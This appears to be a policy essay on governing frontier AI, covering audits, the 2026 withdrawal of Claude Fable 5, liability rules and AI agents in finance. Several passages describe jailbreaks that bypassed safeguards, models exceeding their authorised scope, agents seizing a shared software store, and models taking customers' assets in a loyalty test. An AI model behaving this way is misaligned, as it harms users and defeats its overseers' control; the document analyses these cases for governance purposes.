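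The best evidence on remedies comes from factory pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

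Illinois could copy most of this before its audits start in 2028. Developers would pay into a fund, the state would assign auditors at random from a register like the one in AB 1405, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment requires enough competent auditors, though, and few organisations can currently audit a frontier developer. Until there are more, the repeated tests are the most important part, and a government institute should run them. It should publish how often the repeated tests confirm each auditor's results, because lenient auditors would then risk public exposure.

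## Releasing a model, withdrawing it and paying for harm

Outside evaluators may find a model dangerous, but in most cases its developer still decides whether to release it. In June 2026 the American government overrode Anthropic's decision to release its most capable public model, three days after the launch. No statute set out a procedure for doing this, and the model's users had no warning.

### Deciding how to release a model

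Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide how much to test it, who should get it first, which functions to block, what to monitor afterwards, and under what conditions to withdraw it.

Testing should cover the model both with and without its safeguards. Removing them lets evaluators see what someone could do after stealing the model or finding a jailbreak, which is a technique for bypassing safeguards, while leaving them on shows what ordinary customers will get. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that developers often give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

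In a staged release, the developer gives access to a few vetted users first and widens access as evidence accumulates. Suppose 200 organisations each give a new model 50 tasks a day for 30 days. If none of those 300,000 tasks ends in serious damage, the rule of 3/n puts the failure rate below about one in 100,000. This result is better evidence about accidents than about misuse, because vetted users such as a bank's security team are not trying to build a weapon.

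Anthropic at first judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos model and let only a handful of organisations use it, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The public version, Claude Fable 5, and the restricted one, Claude Mythos 5, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic kept this division in September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

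Fable's most important safeguards are its classifiers, which are themselves smaller AI systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. A wider safety margin stops more harmful requests but also blocks more innocent ones. If a model received 100 million requests a day, 10,000 of them harmful, cutting the share of harmful requests that get through from 5% to 1% would stop 400 more of them. If the wider margin also raised the share of innocent requests blocked from 0.1% to 1%, about 900,000 more innocent requests would fail each day. That may be justified to prevent help with attacks on power grids, but it would not be justified to prevent rude jokes.

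Monitoring catches some of what the classifiers miss. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a practice some customers dislike. It has also proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the worst jailbreaks, the company promises to start work on countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not say which score would make it withdraw the model. Developers should decide that before launch, when they don't yet have to weigh customers' anger at losing the model.

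### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. Two days later OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days". Because the stages were only days apart, the company could learn little from one before starting the next, so the restriction on hacking protected the public more than the gradual rollout did.

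By contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A filter can stop a customer from asking for a cyberattack, but it is much less useful against a model that exceeds its instructions. The model might do so while booking a flight or tidying a database, so blocking any one function would not prevent it. On the evidence OpenAI has described, shelving the model was the right decision.

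Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and release when they called for stricter rules. The pauses are evidence that companies can refuse to release a model. But OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with the same test results, and no American official would have had clear legal power to stop it.

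### The June executive order

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but held off because he feared it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order he signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

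Under the order, agencies design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence.

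The test deals only with hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The White House also had no plans to publish the framework, though officials reviewed a draft with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft on 4 August (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. The White House finalised the framework that month and still did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

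Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to fail them. That reason does not apply to the procedure. The public could know who decides, how long they have and what happens after a bad result without learning how to hack a power station.

### How the government withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary.

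At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including those in the United States and on its own staff. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

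The National Law Review (2026) describes this as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Britain's AI Security Institute was among the users who lost access to the models, which it was evaluating at the time.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, gave the government's side in public. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks and "it wasn't based on a phone call". He also said the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve the letter (S&P Global, 2026).

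In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

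Anthropic later tested whether Fable was unusually dangerous. Every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. This is the strongest evidence on either side, and it suggests that the withdrawal removed little danger. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, and no outside group has published a check of its results. Sacks also had a point if the company refused to fix the fault, because within about two weeks of the model going offline, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

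On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again and said Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards for releases (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also only to partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

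The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to impose the licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria and offered no hearing or appeal. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". After that, a developer would be unwise to treat the June order as purely voluntary.

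### Whether using a model is an export

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the directive. It had built its product on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

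The case depended on what counts as an export. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable customer receives only answers to questions, not the model's parameters or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that providing answers is probably not a release of technology, because the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

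The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might ask Fable millions of questions and train a copy on the answers. In response, the essay compares Fable to ordinary software. Experts can sometimes recover a finished program's source code, yet the rule on foreigners inside the country does not cover finished programs. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal theory plausible, since a particular answer, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled information. However, the letter restricted the entire model. He also points out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

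Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court decided the question. The government can therefore use the same power again, and the next company to receive such a letter will know no more about its rights than Anthropic did.

### What a withdrawal procedure needs

Written reasons would have helped both sides in June. If the department had described the jailbreak in its letter, Anthropic could have started testing other models against it that evening. Officials could give any secret details to employees with security clearance and to a judge.

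An order also needs a standard of proof, which should be higher the longer the order lasts. A credible report might justify a three-day suspension. To continue it for a month, the government should have to show that an independent team has reproduced the problem and that the model adds something dangerous to what is already available. Independence matters here because Amazon sells its own AI models and invests in Anthropic.

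*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a new agency that could start a 72-hour emergency review and then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days, and the order would lapse if it missed that deadline. CAISI, which would supply the expertise, has only about 30 staff. Three days would be enough for them only if they had already tested the model before release and had just one new claim to check.

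Rasser's proposal also matches the remedy to the danger:

| What the review finds | What the agency does | What most customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | Requires a repair and monitoring | A few more refusals |
| Moderate help with misuse | Sets conditions, narrows access and requires more logging | Some have to apply for certain functions |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporarily restricts access until the developer fixes the safeguards | Many lose the model for a time |
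| An acute threat to national security | Issues an emergency order and starts a classified review | The model may go offline at once |

Fable belonged in the first row by Anthropic's account and in the third or fourth by Sacks's. The department went straight to a remedy suited to the fourth row without publishing any finding that the case belonged there.

Appeal is the hardest part to design, because a ruling that takes two months comes too late for a company losing customers every day. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require a judge's order before a model is halted. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek that order, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. It would have to convince the judge that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape could foreseeably, and soon,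 cause harm on the scale that California's SB 53 calls catastrophic, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

That would protect companies perhaps too well, because an attack could spread across a country's hospitals while lawyers were still drafting the application. A better rule would combine the two proposals. The agency could suspend a model on its own authority for 72 hours but would need a judge's approval to go further.

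Finally, users need continuity. A firm that depends on a model may have connected it to dozens of internal tools, and its staff may not know which ones. Switching to an older model takes minutes if the firm has prepared, but the replacement may behave differently, so a hospital would want to test it first. A withdrawal order should leave the previous model running wherever that is safe, as happened with Claude Opus 4.8. It should also exempt researchers working on the fault. When the danger is not urgent, customers should get notice. Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, advises companies to cover sudden withdrawals in their contracts and have a substitute ready.

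Regulators also benefit when users prepare for a model to be withdrawn. If half a country's clinics stopped working whenever a model went offline, ministers would be afraid to withdraw it, even if it had become very dangerous.

Allied governments drew a different lesson, that a country relying on others for technology can suddenly lose access to it. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who said that such a nation "can be unplugged overnight". A country is best protected against this if it runs a model on its own computers.

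### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can copy and run it. A government could order the developer to take down the official download, but this would not affect the copies people already had. If 10,000 people had downloaded the model and 99.9% of them deleted it, ten would still have copies, and any one of them could put the model back online for people anywhere to download.

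A user running a private copy can also avoid the other safeguards. They can leave out the classifiers, nobody monitors their conversations, and a modest amount of further training can remove the model's tendency to refuse.

Nobody can take the model away once it is released. This creates the danger, but it also lets researchers examine the model without asking its developer and lets a hospital in Lyon keep using it whatever the US government decides.

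A regulator therefore has to decide before the parameters are public. Somebody will remove an open-weight model's safeguards and try to retrain it for dangerous work, so evaluators should do both when they test it. A developer can still stage the release by first offering the model through its own servers for several months, then publishing the parameters only if nothing alarming happens.

Open-weight models also limit what a government can achieve by withdrawing other models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with published parameters, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. If that finding is right, a determined attacker in June could have used Kimi instead.

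### Who pays when a model causes harm

Withdrawing a model does nothing for people it has already hurt. To get compensation, most of them would have to sue.

To win a negligence claim, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A classic American test, set out by Judge Learned Hand in 1947, treats a company as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Hugging Face could make a strong negligence case over the July attack, because OpenAI's staff knew by 5 July that agents had taken over a shared software store, yet the staff restarted the tests two days later. Most victims would know much less, and the evidence would be in the developer's logs.

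Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The victim does not have to prove what a competent AI laboratory should have done, and the developer has a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. But the developer might also have to pay for crimes that customers commit with a useful product, and might then withdraw the product from everyone. Strict liability suits harm done by a developer's own escaped agents better than harm that a customer deliberately causes.

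The White House has set up a group to consider how existing liability law applies to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces through a later update. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

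The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover a company's lost profits or property used only for business, so neither Legion nor Hugging Face could have claimed under it. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may leave people harmed by some open-weight models with nobody to sue. Unless a country chooses otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability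 by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably rely on that defence often, since they do not fully understand their own models.

Each member state must write the directive into national law by the same date, 9 December. If a country is late, a victim generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would have to interpret the old national law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allowed, and the victim might have to sue the state for any loss that law didn't cover. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

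### When the harm is larger than the firm

All these rules assume that the company can pay. Consider a firm worth $50 billion whose model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year would halve the risk. For society, the expected saving is:

0.5% × $1,000 billion = $5 billion

The precaution is clearly worth buying. But the firm can't lose more than the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected saving is:

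0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion

The firm would spend $2 billion to save $0.25 billion, so it won't take the precaution. Neither strict liability nor a negligence rule changes this. The firm would plainly be negligent under Hand's test, but even if taking the precaution freed it from all liability, it would save only $0.5 billion a year, a quarter of the cost.

Compulsory insurance could help by putting somebody else's money at risk. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the firm and to charge less if it takes the precaution. The premium would have to fall by at least $2 billion a year, which requires cover of about $400 billion:

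0.5% × $400 billion = $2 billion

That is eight times the firm's value and more than half the capital of all the world's reinsurers, which the broker Aon put at roughly $700 billion at the end of 2024. American nuclear operators share the cost of a serious accident afterward, but their pool comes to only about $16 billion. A similar pool of AI developers would at least give each of them a reason to complain about a reckless competitor. Compulsory insurance is worth having for accidents that cost a few billion dollars, but insurers probably won't sell enough to cover one that costs a trillion.

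In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, they should award punitive damages for smaller accidents caused by the same kind of failure. In the example, the expected harm that the firm would never pay for is 1% × $950 billion, or $9.5 billion a year. If the same weakness also causes a minor accident once every two years on average, a court could add $19 billion to the damages for each one.

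If the precaution also halves the risk of minor accidents, it saves the firm $4.75 billion a year in punitive damages. With the original $0.25 billion, the firm saves $5 billion, the same amount as society, so it buys the precaution. A regulator doesn't have to choose the precaution, which is an advantage when the firm understands its model best.

The scheme works only if minor accidents are common enough. If they happened once in 20 years, the punitive damages for each would have to be $190 billion, which the firm would again be unable to pay. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual loss. For an accident that cost $100 million, that would allow about $900 million instead of $19 billion, so Congress would have to create a different kind of penalty and defend it in court. A firm that expected to pay $19 billion for a small accident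 would also have a strong incentive to hide it, while regulators want companies to report even near misses.

Weil's proposal would still improve on ordinary damages for risks that give some warning. It can't deter a catastrophe that comes without smaller accidents first, and if that catastrophe killed a great many people, no award could compensate them. For such irreversible harm, the law has to require precautions before release.

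A regulator that did so would have to estimate the risk, and its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. In the example, the precaution is worth its cost only if the yearly risk is above 0.4%. Suppose the regulator can't tell whether the risk is 0.2% or 2%. If it requires the precaution and the risk is 0.2%, the firm spends $2 billion to prevent $1 billion of expected harm, a net loss of $1 billion a year. If it doesn't require the precaution and the risk is 2%, the net loss is $8 billion a year. The regulator should therefore require the precaution unless it thinks 0.2% is at least eight times as likely as 2%.

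## Letting AI systems handle money

Rules on releasing a model apply however customers use it, while financial law adds duties that depend on the task. An adviser owes the client loyalty, a bank needs the customer's authority to make a payment, a lender has to treat applicants fairly, and a trader must not mislead the market. Each duty becomes harder to apply when an AI agent does the work.

So far, most financial agents assist people rather than replace them. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a British survey published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out.

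### Advice, payments, credit and trading

An American investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first. Since 2020, American brokers have also had to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment. British rules require a personal recommendation to be suitable, so the adviser has to ask about the client's income, goals and ability to bear losses.

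A chatbot can ask the same questions as a financial adviser, but a saver who asks a general-purpose chatbot where to put £20,000 may be dealing with a company that has never registered as an adviser. Nikhil Rathi, who runs Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told MPs in October that tools giving general information instead of an individual recommendation are outside regulation. He thought the boundary might eventually have to move, but called that a question for society and Parliament. The boundary already looks hard to defend, because if the chatbot knows the saver's salary, age and debts from earlier conversations, its "general" information may be as personal as an adviser's.

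Loyalty is also harder to check in a model than in a human adviser, whose commission appears in a document. A model's bias toward its owner's funds might exist only in its parameters. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring firms to eliminate such conflicts of interest, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so firms are still governed by the older duties. Researchers have tested loyalty by asking language models to play the head of a financial firm that could repay its debts with customers' assets. The models differed widely in how readily they took the money, so a firm that replaces one model with another should test the new one's loyalty as well as its arithmetic.

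A bank may move a customer's money only with the customer's consent, so the central duty in payments is authorisation. If a woman tells her AI agent to book a holiday and it buys non-refundable flights for the wrong week, she has authorised the agent but not that purchase. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, lists disputes, liability for mistakes and consent to multiple transactions among the unsettled questions. The British Treasury plans to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

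American law limits what consumers lose when a thief makes an electronic transfer, but that protection generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave access to the account. If courts treat an AI agent like such a person, a customer whose agent makes a mistake could be worse off than a victim of theft.

American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. A model can discriminate without using any of these characteristics, because details such as where someone shops may correlate with them. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) notes that banks score borrowers with decision trees and neural networks. A loan officer can follow a short decision tree step by step, but not a neural network. The board suggests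 using more explainable systems where feasible, or adding other controls.

A language model can always write a plausible reason for rejecting a loan application, which makes it harder to notice when the stated reason isn't the real one. If a lender tells an applicant that it rejected her for changing jobs too recently, it should rerun the application with five more years in her current job. If the model still rejects her, the reason was wrong or incomplete. The EU classifies this kind of credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI.

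Spoofing is the illegal practice of trying to move a price by placing orders that the trader intends to cancel. An AI agent rewarded only for profit could discover it by trial and error. American law defines the offence by intent, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that either the software or its owner had that intent. A duty on the firm to detect and stop spoofing would be easier to enforce. According to Breeden, trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, so regulators have some time to write such a rule.

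### What financial regulators want

The Bank of England's position moved during 2026. In April it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). On 30 June Breeden told a conference of central bankers that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to involve a person in everything an agent does. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called the speech a potential shift after years of officials insisting that existing rules were enough.

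The FCA is more cautious. Rathi is not asking for new powers over AI yet, and the FCA expects firms to make senior managers personally responsible for their AI systems. But it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover significant AI failures and near misses. That is more than the American state laws on frontier models require, and regulators of other industries could copy it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally but cannot bind them. In its final guidance of 15 October, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The FSB also deleted its June draft's advice that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret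 goals in unexpected ways.

An AI agent's behaviour may change overnight because somebody gave it a new tool or prompt, a risk the FSB points out in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A bank therefore has less reason to expect good work in April from an agent that handled invoices well in March than from a clerk with the same record.

In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, has mostly applied its existing rules. In its December 2025 oversight report, it warned that AI agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended.

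Breeden's and the FSB's positions are compatible if firms require human approval only for the actions that could do the most damage, though someone has to decide which actions those are.

### What limits on an agent cost

A household might let an agent pay its bills from an account holding $40,000. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a year, 24 of them above $500, and gets an average of one in 1,000 wrong, the chance of at least one error during the year is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000).

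Most errors will be minor, such as ordering the groceries twice. But suppose that in one error out of ten, the agent misplaces a decimal point or accepts a forged invoice and tries to send more than $500 to the wrong place. Without a limit on payments, the chance of losing money this way during the year is about 9.5%, and the agent could send everything in the account.

The table compares three safeguards, assuming the owner checks the account once a week, misses one in ten alerts and carelessly approves one in 20 bad payments.

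| Safeguard | Worst loss | Yearly chance of a wrong payment above $500 | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 9.5% | None |
| Cap of $500 per payment and $1,000 per day | $500 from one payment, or $7,000 if a fault repeats all week | 0% | The owner makes 24 payments by hand |
| Alert and 24-hour delay above $500 | $40,000 if the owner misses the alert | 1% | 24 payments arrive a day late |
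| Owner's approval above $500 | $40,000 if the owner approves a bad payment | 0.5% | 24 interruptions, and payments wait while the owner sleeps |

The main difference between a delay and an approval rule is that if the owner does nothing, a delayed payment goes through and a payment awaiting approval does not. Approval is therefore safer for someone who often ignores messages, but they could lose a hotel room that they had to book within the hour.

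Neither of these safeguards restricts small payments. A faulty agent could empty the account in 80 payments of $500, and a fraudster who knew the threshold could ask for $499. The household also needs a daily cap, or a separate account for the agent that never holds more than $2,000. The separate account limits the damage from any one failure to $2,000, and the owner only has to top it up every few weeks.

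Lowering the approval threshold can increase risk. If the household required approval for every payment above $50, it might receive 400 requests a year instead of 24. An owner who grew tired of them and approved half of the bad payments would raise the yearly chance of a large wrong payment from 0.5% to 4.9%. A bank should therefore check how often its customers reject requests, since 10,000 approvals in a row may mean either that the agent is excellent or that customers have stopped reading the requests.

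### When every agent sells at once

A saver can limit what her own agent does, but not what other people's agents do. Suppose 100,000 savers each have an agent, and each day every agent has a 1% chance of deciding to sell $10,000 of shares. If the agents decide independently, about 1,000 will sell on a typical day, for a total of $10 million. The number of sellers will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, and the market can easily absorb their sales.

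Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model and react to the same headlines. On one day in 100 they all sell, sending $1 billion of shares to the market within minutes, and on the other days none of them do. The daily average is still $10 million, and no agent is more likely to sell than before.

The household safeguards don't help here. Each sale is an ordinary $10,000 transaction that a saver's cap might well allow. A 24-hour delay would move all the sales to the next day, and an approval rule would require 100,000 worried people to decide whether to sell while prices were falling. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined this danger in November, and that the Bank warned increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility.

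Automatic trading limits are much older than AI agents, and the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 while trading without them. On 1 August, it began using new trading software on seven of its eight servers. A technician had missed the eighth, which still contained an old function that nobody had used for years. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders in response to 212 from customers.

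The SEC's 2013 order against Knight describes several chances to stop the losses. The firm's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. While the losses mounted, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

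If Knight Capital's losses had built up evenly, stopping all trading after one minute would have kept them to about $10 million. A trading limit therefore has to block orders automatically and run outside the program it restrains. Staff should look for the cause only after trading has stopped. An SEC rule already required Knight to have automatic controls, so regulators also need to test the controls.

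A limit at each firm would have saved Knight, but it wouldn't stop a wave of selling in which 1,000 firms each sell a little. American exchanges have market-wide circuit breakers for that. They halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, though late in the day only a 20% fall stops it. Breeden suggests exploring similar guardrails for faulty AI models. A pause gives people time to find out that a headline was false. It helps less if nobody intervenes, because agents built on the same model may all sell again when trading resumes.

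### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Early experiments are more reassuring than the example of 100,000 savers. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a laboratory market where people are known to produce bubbles and crashes. Traders buy and sell an asset whose underlying value they can work out from its expected dividends. Some markets contained only copies of one model, and in others different models competed.

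The models mostly traded close to the asset's underlying value and did not reproduce the large bubbles that people create. This held when the researchers changed the dividends unexpectedly and when the models had played before. The models' written strategies also varied less than people's and relied more on the asset's value.

Economists have also repeated a classic herding experiment with language models. Each participant receives a private clue about an asset's value, sees what earlier participants did, and then chooses whether to trade. The models relied more on their own clues than people do, which makes a herd less likely. But instructions that guided them towards maximising profit could lead them to follow the crowd, and owners will probably give their trading agents very similar instructions.

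Low variation among the models is good when they are right about what an asset is worth. They can calculate this in the laboratory, but nobody can calculate the value of a bank's shares during a panic. If all the agents share one mistaken estimate, fewer traders will take the other side of the trade. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI traders won't panic as humans ordinarily do, but much weaker evidence that they won't share an error.

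In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank put language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare the models with agents that follow fixed rules, find out what makes their trades move together, and see whether they amplify a shock. The project should include a run in which every model receives the same false report, because diversity between models would matter most there.

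Regulators also need to know which models real traders use. A firm could report which model each of its agents runs on and how much that agent trades, without revealing its strategy. If one model directed 40% of trading in a market, the regulator could ask its largest users to move some of their trading to another model. This information would also help if a government withdrew the model, as the American government did with Claude Fable 5 at about 90 minutes' notice. A withdrawal could make many agents stop buying at the same moment, which can hurt a market almost as much as if they all sold.

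### The warning to American banks in April 2026

An AI system can threaten a bank that has never used it. On 7 April 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and were protecting their systems. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*.

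Anthropic said that its model Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser if a user directed it to. A few organisations, including JPMorgan Chase, had early access so that they could repair important software before similar models became available. Most details of Bessent and Powell's meeting with bank CEOs came from unnamed people, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed on television that the two had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers (Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

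Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that many of the bankers were already in Washington for an industry meeting, which made calling them together much easier than acting on the warning. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that banks feared an outage that would leave them unable to send money. Such an outage could keep customers from receiving their wages even if their bank was solvent.

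The banks summoned were all large enough for regulators to consider them important to the whole financial system. Smaller banks use much of the same software, and patches made for the large banks can expose the smaller ones. Breeden explains that attackers can study a published patch to find the weakness it fixes, then use that weakness against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. She also says that open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that held for Mythos, attackers would be able to download a comparable model starting some time between August and December 2026.

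Installing patches in a hurry is also risky. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Banks therefore need to recover quickly as well as defend themselves. Breeden asks whether they should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to take over one another's basic functions during a disruption, as Ukrainian banks have prepared to do since 2022. Deposit insurance protects customers when a bank runs out of money, but they have no similar guarantee that they can still pay for food while its computers are down.

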